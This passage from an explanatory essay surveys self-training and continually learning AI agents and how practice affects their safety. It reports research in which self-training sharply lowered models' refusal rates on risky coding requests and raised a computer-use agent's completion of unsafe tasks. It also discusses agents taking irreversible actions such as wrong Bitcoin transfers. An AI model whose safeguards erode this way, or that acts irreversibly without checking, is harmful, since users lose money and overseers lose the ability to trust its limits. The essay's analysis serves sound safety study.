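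The study is still useful because the instructions include questions about consequences, which a vote doesn't measure. If ten sampled plans all sent the Bitcoin to the first address, a rule requiring seven matching answers would allow the transfer.

### From kitchen shelves to written tasks

VDS draws its candidate goals from a known space, such as the positions in a kitchen, but nobody can list every written task. The Challenger therefore has to generate tasks, and some will make no sense. As a result, engineers can't assume that a threshold calibrated on the Challenger's problems will work for users' requests.

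VDS and R-Zero differ more in their source of feedback. VDS's critics learn from the outcomes of the agent's attempts, so practice can reduce the mistakes they share. R-Zero's Solver learns from a majority vote among its own answers, so practice can reinforce a mistake that most of them share. Some self-training systems use feedback from outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026), for example, trains an agent to answer questions using an external search environment.

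Practice on text is also safer than practice in a kitchen. A wrong answer about seating plans breaks nothing, so the Solver can attempt thousands of problems that it should decline if a user posed them. This advantage disappears when an agent practises with live tools, because one that practised ambiguous transfers with a real wallet could lose the money on its first attempt. It would need simulated accounts, as in ToolEmu, just as the robot needs plastic glasses.

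Even harmless attempts can change what a model refuses. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after training on self-generated data. On a test of risky coding requests, one model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and another's from 32.5% to 5.0%. A computer-use agent completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. Engineers would therefore have to retest a model's refusals after each update, including updates from practice without tools.

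### Agents that learn in use

*Position* (2026) says that reinforcement-learning agents typically stop learning once people start using them, and argues that they should continue whenever they still receive a reward signal. Several recent language-model agents keep adapting, but they separate practice from users' requests in different ways, and some hardly separate them at all.

*MetaClaw* (2026) updates the model's weights only when the user seems to be away, which it infers from a sleep schedule, an idle keyboard and mouse, or a meeting in the user's calendar. Training pauses when the user returns. It does this to avoid interrupting the user, since the agent briefly stops responding while it loads new weights. The schedule doesn't make the updates any safer, and after an overnight update the agent may refuse different things than it did the day before.

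*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that watches what someone does on their computer and offers help. It also runs its updates in idle periods, but it practices by making real suggestions to the user. A suggestion scores 1 if the user engages with it and 0 if they reject it. When Coco stays silent, there is no response to score, so it looks at what the user does next for signs that it missed a chance to help. The paper acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than a direct response.

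The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) also has no separate practice phase. It learns from completed requests without changing its weights. When told only whether it had completed each request correctly, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as a version that looked up documents but didn't learn. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. Because this feedback comes from outside the model, it can expose a mistake that all the model's answers share, as a mentor could. But it arrives after the agent has acted, which is too late for actions that can't be undone, such as a Bitcoin transfer.

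In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025), a model that is uncertain about a request generates one similar example as a separate practice task, then makes a small update to its weights by training on it. Like DISCOVER, it responds to a hard request by practising. In one variant, a stronger model writes the example, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its own answer.

For an agent with live tools, engineers could combine this approach with the instructions to quit. The agent would put the real request on hold and practise a similar transfer with a simulated wallet. It would still have to ask the user which of the two addresses to use, because it could not learn that from practice.
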